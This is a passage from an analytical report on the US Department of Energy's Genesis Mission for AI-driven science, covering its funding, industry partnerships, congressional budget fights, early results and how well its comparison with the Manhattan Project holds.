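Credits are useful to scientists who would otherwise buy the same services, but a laboratory can't use them to pay a technician or repair a microscope. Their dollar value depends on the prices the companies charge, so a billion dollars of credits may cost a company much less than that to provide. The White House nonetheless counted the $2.4 billion towards the "over $6 billion" of science initiatives it announced in October, according to *White House Announces Over $6B in Science Initiatives* (Edwards, 2026).

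Companies are also helping to build new supercomputers. DOE is working with AMD on Lux, and with Nvidia and Oracle on two machines at Argonne. The smaller of these, Equinox, has 10,000 of Nvidia's AI chips, and Solstice is to have 100,000 of a later model. Nvidia puts Solstice's speed at 5,000 exaflops, a figure that AI chips reach with low-precision arithmetic. It can't be compared directly with the record set by Frontier at Oak Ridge, which is thousands of times lower but is for the high-precision arithmetic that physical simulations often need. DOE attributes the new machines to "novel public-private partnerships", a phrase that leaves open who owns them and how the partners will divide the computing time.

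In June, DOE and Japan began a $1 billion partnership, which made Japan the first foreign country to join the Genesis Mission.

### Congress and the 2027 budget

Members of both parties have praised the mission's aims. At a House hearing in December 2025, Brian Babin, the Republican chair of the Science Committee, credited the 2025 budget law with helping to start it. Deborah Ross, a Democrat, was also enthusiastic but warned that the administration's cuts to DOE, cancellation of grants and dismissal of scientists would damage the mission.

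The administration then proposed to spend more on AI and less on the Office of Science, which funds most of the Department of Energy's basic research. In its 2027 request, the department asked for $7.14 billion for the office, $1.1 billion (13%) less than in 2026, and made AI its primary focus. The cut would leave the other sciences competing for what remained. Liu (2026), in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, had already reported in April that budget cuts at the agencies leading the mission could undermine it.

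The White House also asked for $1.2 billion for a new DOE office of AI and quantum technology, but both chambers rejected the request, according to Wilkinson. In November, the Senate's appropriations committee released a draft that would allow up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three DOE offices. This is less than two fifths of the White House's request, although the two sums don't cover exactly the same work. In late November, DOE was still operating at 2026 spending levels under a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December.

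Gil told Wilkinson that he had "no bigger priority" than Congress and was giving legislators demonstrations and technical help. He thought the mission was making good progress but said it was "limited by funding at the scale of the impact we ought to be having", a limit that companies' credits had not removed.

### Whether Genesis takes money from other research

Critics say DOE is funding Genesis at the expense of other science. *DOE’s AI Genesis Mission Shifts Funds From Traditional Grants*, by Granted AI, a company that sells grant-writing software, put the amount at nearly 10% of the Office of Science's budget. In another article, Granted AI (2026) argued that nuclear physics was "paying first", and that with a flat budget, every dollar for Genesis has to come from something else.

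In November 2026, Gil "pushed back" on reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

The 10% figure is doubtful because it would amount to more than $800 million. The December awards and the advertised competition totaled about $613 million, and some of that came from the 2025 budget law. It is also in Granted AI's commercial interest to worry researchers about their grants. The general argument is stronger, because the Institute for Progress also traced most of the money to DOE's ordinary budget and the laboratories' own research funds.

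How much other scientists lost depends on how DOE used that money. If it put the Genesis name on AI projects it already planned to fund, as it seems to have done with some of the December awards, nobody lost a grant. If it moved money from nuclear physics into a new AI competition, some nuclear physicists lost grants, although others may have won back some of the money by proposing projects that use AI. The Genesis awards include physics projects, such as one led by MIT to speed up calculations about fundamental particles.

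Observers had raised this worry before the competition, when DOE reorganised itself in late 2025. They told the journalist Adrian Cho that the Office of Science could shrink and be left with whatever research fitted nowhere else. "We can't abandon the rest of science," said one, who asked not to be named.

### Results

Gil told the House committee in December 2025 that AI models were already 100, 1,000 or even 10,000 times faster than traditional systems. These figures can be accurate for a single step, such as replacing a slow simulation with a fast approximation. They don't mean that a whole research project goes 1,000 times faster, because scientists still have to make the material, run the experiment and check whether the approximation was right.

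At the same hearing, Gil proposed to judge the mission by its computing capacity, the size and quality of its datasets, the problem-solving ability of its models, and how many scientists adopt them. DOE can measure all four, but they mostly describe the tools and their use, while the mission's stated goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science. A laboratory could double its computing power and its number of AI users without making more discoveries.

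The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Summit Agenda* (2026) for July lists four three-minute talks on "real, recent progress" in mathematics, imaging, the electricity grid and national security. In October, Gil said that the Phase II teams had "already demonstrated what is possible" with AI, but his statement included no measurements.

It is too early to judge the competition by its results. A nine-month project chosen on 22 July 2026 could not finish before late April 2027, even if the team signed its contract and started work that day.

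## How well the comparison with the Manhattan Project holds

The officials who run the Genesis Mission make a more modest comparison than the one most critics attack. In the order, Trump compared the mission to the Manhattan Project only in urgency and ambition. Rick Stevens of Argonne, one of the mission's main designers, likened its ambition to Apollo's and only its urgency to the Manhattan Project's, according to *The Industrialization of Research* (2026). In the week of the launch, Gil told laboratory staff in *Under Secretary Gil's Letter to the Community* (2025) that the wartime project had worked in secret under federal direction alone, whereas Genesis would need partners throughout American science. Pointing out that Genesis is neither secret nor a weapon therefore does not contradict any of them.

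### Money

Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, worked out the cost of both projects for members of Congress who wanted a similar push on energy. The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion between 1942 and 1946, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars. In its most expensive year, it took 1% of federal spending and 0.4% of GDP. Apollo also peaked at 0.4% of GDP.

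The US economy now produces roughly $32 trillion a year, and 0.4% of that is $128 billion.

| | Amount | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | $128 billion, scaled to today's economy | 0.4% |
| Federal pledges to Genesis, if agencies spent them all in one year | $5 billion | 0.016% |
| Capital spending planned for 2026 by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | Up to about $740 billion | 2.3% |

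The pledges come to about one twenty-fifth of the Manhattan Project's peak share. That fraction overstates Genesis's relative size, because agencies will spread the money over several years and already had much of it in their budgets. The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (2026) puts all federal research spending at roughly $200 billion a year, and Genesis would need nearly two thirds of that to match the Manhattan Project's peak share.

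The companies' figure, which adds up plans that Fortune reported in October 2026, is too high for a strict comparison because it includes Amazon's warehouses and data centres abroad. Gil's letter has a narrower figure of more than $2 trillion for computing and data centres planned in the United States over five years. That is $400 billion a year, or 1.25% of GDP, which is still about three times the bomb project's peak share.

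The AI industry has spent more than the Manhattan Project did, while the Genesis Mission's spending is tiny beside the project's. Gil answers that the government should use the companies' investments because it can't match them. This is sensible, but a data centre that a company builds to serve paying customers helps a fusion laboratory only if the company lends it some computing time. The companies have promised Genesis contributions worth about $2.5 billion, which would barely change the table.

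### Owner or tenant

In *Likening Trump's AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken*, an opinion article for the South China Morning Post, Zhang Zhipeng argued that the US government had gone from owner to "mere tenant". During the war, the government seized the land, hired the scientists, set the agenda and controlled the patents, even though firms such as DuPont and Chrysler did some of the work. Now, in Zhang's view, it queues up to buy technology that it neither owns nor understands.

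Part of this argument rests on a misreading. Zhang thought section 3 of the order required Wright to secure access to proprietary datasets, meaning that he had to get them from companies. But the order lists "secure access to appropriate datasets" among the things the Platform must provide, so "secure" is an adjective meaning safe from theft and leaks. The datasets also include federal ones, which the government already has. Zhang shortened another instruction in a way that makes Wright seem to be looking for computers only among industry partners, although the order puts DOE's own machines first.

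The tenant argument still holds for AI models. Private companies own the leading ones, and the Institute for Progress (IFP) notes that these companies often have more computing power, talent and money for AI-driven science than federal laboratories do. A scientist who uses a company's model through the Platform is a customer, even if the company donated the credits.

But DOE owns particle accelerators, X-ray sources and decades of experimental records, and companies join the consortium partly to use them. IFP's worry is therefore nearly the opposite of Zhang's. It wants DOE to make sure federal scientists learn from industry, so that the partnerships don't simply hand public data and expertise to companies. Zhang's contrast is fairest on patents, because the wartime government controlled them and Trump left the ownership of Genesis discoveries to later policies.

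### One goal or thirty-three

*America's Genesis Mission* (Li, 2025) argued that AI is the wrong kind of technology to compare with the bomb. Its author, Li Yan, writes from the side of a US rival, as the director of an institute for technology and cyber security at a state-backed think tank in Beijing. He argued that the bomb's builders concentrated resources on specific engineering problems to achieve a single breakthrough, whereas AI advances through continual improvements in data, algorithms and computing, made in many places. Chinese developers made progress even without the best chips, which Li took as evidence that more computing power is not the only way to advance AI.

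The bomb was less of a single breakthrough than Li suggests. Nobody knew which way of producing the fuel would work, so the Army built plants for both uranium and plutonium. But the project did have one unmistakable test of success, the explosion in the New Mexico desert in July 1945.

Li also thought that Washington was trying to control the whole course of AI discovery from one central platform, but Genesis is more dispersed than that. DOE has chosen nearly 300 teams, and companies continue to develop their models as they like. This approach suits AI, which is itself a dispersed technology, but it is not much like Los Alamos.

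IFP made the simplest version of this objection when it wrote that the Manhattan Project "had one goal, not 26". DOE has since raised the number of challenges to 33. IFP also pointed out that building a general platform and solving particular problems are different jobs, and advised DOE to decide which came first. In Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026), Gil listed further targets: quantum computers that are not prone to errors by 2028, commercially viable fusion plants in the 2030s, and 100,000 trained scientists and engineers within a decade. Anyone will be able to check whether these targets are met, but together they don't amount to a single goal, unless that goal is to double the productivity of research. Officials have not said how they will measure that.

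A 2009 bill in Congress proposed a "New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence" with seven technical aims, including cheap biofuel, nuclear fusion and a way to make radioactive waste harmless for at least 5,000 years. The House rejected it as an amendment by 256 votes to 172. Four days later, Stine warned that DOE's energy research differed from the bomb project because it had several goals, which sometimes conflicted, and because it had to produce technologies that private buyers would purchase. The government was the only customer for the bomb in 1945. Genesis resembles the energy research in both respects, except in its work on nuclear weapons.

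### Urgency

Gil told the laboratories to expect an urgency that would feel "deeply uncomfortable". He wanted them to double their productivity in five years, while the country as a whole would have ten. His reasons were the speed of change in computing and competition from China, which he called a race. He also acknowledged that the Manhattan Project had drawn its urgency from an existential threat, the war.

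The rivalry with China is in one way better founded than the fear of a German bomb that drove the Manhattan Project. Germany never had a serious bomb programme, whereas The Next Web reported that Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the best Chinese models less than 3% behind the best American ones in performance. But a German bomb would have been a definite event with an obvious victim, and nobody has described an equivalent event that Genesis must prevent.

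An essay published by CAFE, a legal commentary site, questioned whether the United States and China are competing for the same thing. It argued that while Americans concentrate on the most advanced language models, China has installed far more industrial robots, come to dominate rare earth processing, and given poorer countries free AI models that may make them dependent on its technology. This criticism applies more to American AI policy in general than to Genesis, which includes robotic laboratories and research on critical materials.

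DOE has so far moved quickly for a government department, demonstrating the Platform a month early, although what it showed was limited. But the Army tested an atomic bomb 31 months after Roosevelt gave final approval in December 1942, while Gil describes Genesis as a ten-year effort. Officials may feel a wartime urgency, but they don't have wartime means of acting on it, and DOE can't be sure of its budget from one year to the next.

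### Congress and the language of war

CAFE's main argument was constitutional. Roosevelt could hide a $2 billion weapon from most of Congress because Congress had declared war, but it has not declared war on China. Large peacetime science programmes have gone through Congress. The Human Genome Project, for example, won its funding after the director of the National Institutes of Health testified in 1987. Trump launched Genesis by executive order, and the essay called the phrase "subject to available appropriations" a "constitutional fig leaf".

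The phrase has limited the mission in practice. Congress had given DOE money for scientific AI before Trump signed the order. *Opportunities in AI/ML for the Rubin LSST Dark Energy Science Collaboration* (2026), a paper about AI in astronomy, describes the American Science Cloud as infrastructure that Congress funded. Gil testified publicly about the mission within three weeks of the launch. Both chambers later turned down the White House's request for a new AI and quantum office, a kind of refusal that Groves never faced.

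Still, funding parts of a programme is different from passing a law that establishes it. Gil's position on this is close to the essay's. He told Axios in June 2026 that for Genesis to last, Congress would have to provide more money for research and pass a bipartisan law establishing the mission.

The essay also called Genesis "industrial policy with national security branding", because the government chooses the partners, opens its data and facilities to them, and settles the commercial terms later. This description is largely fair, and Wright had said that he wanted to help the industry move fast. Whether the policy amounts to favouritism depends on who can join. The consortium has grown to about 70 organisations, which suggests that it isn't closed to newcomers. But Anthropic disappeared from DOE's list of partners during its dispute with the Defense Department, so a company's standing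 with the administration may also matter.

CAFE considered it significant that Trump compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, which built a bomb, rather than to Apollo. This choice is weak evidence of a warlike purpose, since the White House also cited Apollo that day.

### Old laboratories

The CSIS analysts Navin Girishankar and Chris Borges considered the mission's ambition "warranted" because China was catching up with American science, and in some areas overtaking it, while research everywhere was becoming less productive. But they had doubts about institutions. They noted that when Vannevar Bush planned the country's post-war research system in 1945, the war had worn down resistance to change and he could create new bodies, whereas Wright has to reform old ones with limited resources and no emergency powers. They warned that "invoking the Manhattan Project" is no substitute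 for such reform.

DOE's long history also gives officials their best argument for the comparison. According to IFP, Brookhaven National Laboratory began a collection of three-dimensional protein structures that grew into the Protein Data Bank. Decades later, Google DeepMind used the bank to train AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and led to a Nobel Prize. No new company could quickly have assembled such a collection, so officials are describing a real advantage when they say that Genesis builds on laboratories descended from the Manhattan Project. But Brookhaven's contribution came from decades of work that anyone could use, almost the opposite of a secret crash programme like the Manhattan Project.

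One supporter, Malmgren (2026), wrote in *AI is Trump's Manhattan Project* that Trump and Kratsios wanted to take control of science from a bureaucracy that protects its dogmas. One of her examples is Barry Marshall, the Australian doctor who drank a broth of bacteria to show that they, not stress or spicy food, caused stomach ulcers. The example shows how stubborn experts can be, but Marshall needed his colleagues to believe him, and more computing power would not have persuaded them. The Manhattan Project is also an odd model for a revolt against experts, because the government relied on some of the most eminent physicists alive.

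Kratsios's own plans for science also bear little resemblance to the way Groves ran the Manhattan Project, though they may be good policy. According to The Next Web, his July report recommended shifting federal money towards individual scientists. It cited a prize that gives researchers up to $700,000 a year for five years without requiring a detailed experimental plan.

### Wellerstein's older objection

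Twelve years before the order, Wellerstein objected to casual talk of new Manhattan Projects, partly because secrecy had kept Congress from supervising the original. He also thought the project's leaders had given far too little thought to what would follow. The Secretary of War did not set up a small committee on post-war questions until May 1945, three months before Hiroshima. The United States ended the war without a coherent policy on atomic energy, wrongly assuming that it could keep a monopoly for a long time. Wellerstein thought only a threat on the scale of a feared Nazi bomb could justify doing anything similar again.

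Officials could reply that praising the Manhattan Project's urgency doesn't mean endorsing its secrecy or the bombing of two cities. That is reasonable, especially as Genesis has public hearings and published awards. The criticism about haste is harder to dismiss, because the government had not finished revising its biosafety rules when Trump launched a programme that could combine AI with automated biology laboratories.

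Wellerstein suggested the Human Genome Project as a possible alternative model. It was a long collaboration between government laboratories, universities and companies, and its main products were tools and methods that other scientists could use. It fits the Genesis Mission far better than the Manhattan Project does. DOE helped lead the genome project, so Wright could also have claimed it as part of his department's history.

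### Basic science

In an article for Big Think, the astrophysicist Ethan Siegel worried that Genesis would become an excuse to move money from fundamental research to the AI and quantum industries. To support this, he calculated that five years of DOE's entire budget would cover only about 12% of the $2 trillion in Gil's letter, which he mistook for the cost of the mission. Gil was describing planned investment across the whole country, most of it private, and had not asked Congress for anything like that sum.

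There are reasons for the worry besides the calculation. Siegel also pointed out that the government had dissolved the panel that had advised it on particle physics since 1967, and that 2025 had already been a bad year for federal research. IFP supports Genesis but urged DOE to keep funding ideas outside the mission, because some fields lack the data or instruments that AI needs.

Particle physicists have a place in the programme. In *Comment for the SCAC Facilities Subcommittee* (2026), the particle physics division of the American Physical Society counted contributions to 20 funded Genesis awards, on subjects such as detector design and experiments that run themselves. But the division was also arguing for two large facilities, the second phase of the DUNE neutrino experiment and a proposed collider called FCC-ee. It described both as critical infrastructure for Genesis, whereas the physics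 alone used to be enough to justify such projects. *The Industrialization of Research* raises the broader concern that national security and industrial competition, rather than the scientific community, now set the mission's priorities.

### Whether Genesis is a state AGI project

CAFE's essay also assumed that Genesis was part of a "race to AGI" with China. This is understandable, given that a year earlier a congressional commission had proposed a government programme to acquire AGI, Wright had spent months talking about an AI race, and the Department of Energy now calls the mission's technology "Super Intelligence".

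Trump had told agencies to use the new name in place of "artificial intelligence", so the name is not evidence of a new goal. The order that launched Genesis doesn't mention AGI, and most of the work DOE has funded is specialised. The largest award is for nuclear power. In another project, GridFM 2.0, a team led by Brookhaven plans to simulate up to a billion situations on the electricity grid in 24 hours, according to DOE. A model that could do this would be very useful to grid planners but couldn't help with unrelated work, such as legal contracts.

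The Platform's design also helps scientists use AI without requiring DOE to build a general system of its own. *Exploring the Genesis Platform Capabilities to Accelerate Scientific Discovery in OPAL* (Rosendo, Souza et al., 2026) describes how the Platform connects the Frontier supercomputer to a laboratory at Oak Ridge that measures the traits of growing plants. The Platform keeps the necessary software running, sends the right version of each model to the right machine, and records how researchers produced each result. It also gives them controlled access to large language models.

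Clare Zhang reported in November 2026 that Gil has called his vision an "Internet of Science". An article in Communications of the ACM, excerpted in Slashdot's *How America's Energy Department is Building a National Platform for Doing Science* (2026), similarly compared the plan to power lines and highways and called it infrastructure policy.

Some facts fit the AGI reading better. Congress's 2025 funding was for self-improving AI models, although only for science and engineering. The planned Solstice supercomputer, with 100,000 AI chips, would be large enough to train a powerful general model, and the case for the AGI reading would be stronger if DOE reserved it for that purpose. So far, DOE's main grant for building shared scientific models is $30 million, far less than the leading companies spend.

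Several of the mission's partners, including OpenAI, want to build AGI. They are paying for that work themselves and started it before Trump signed the order.
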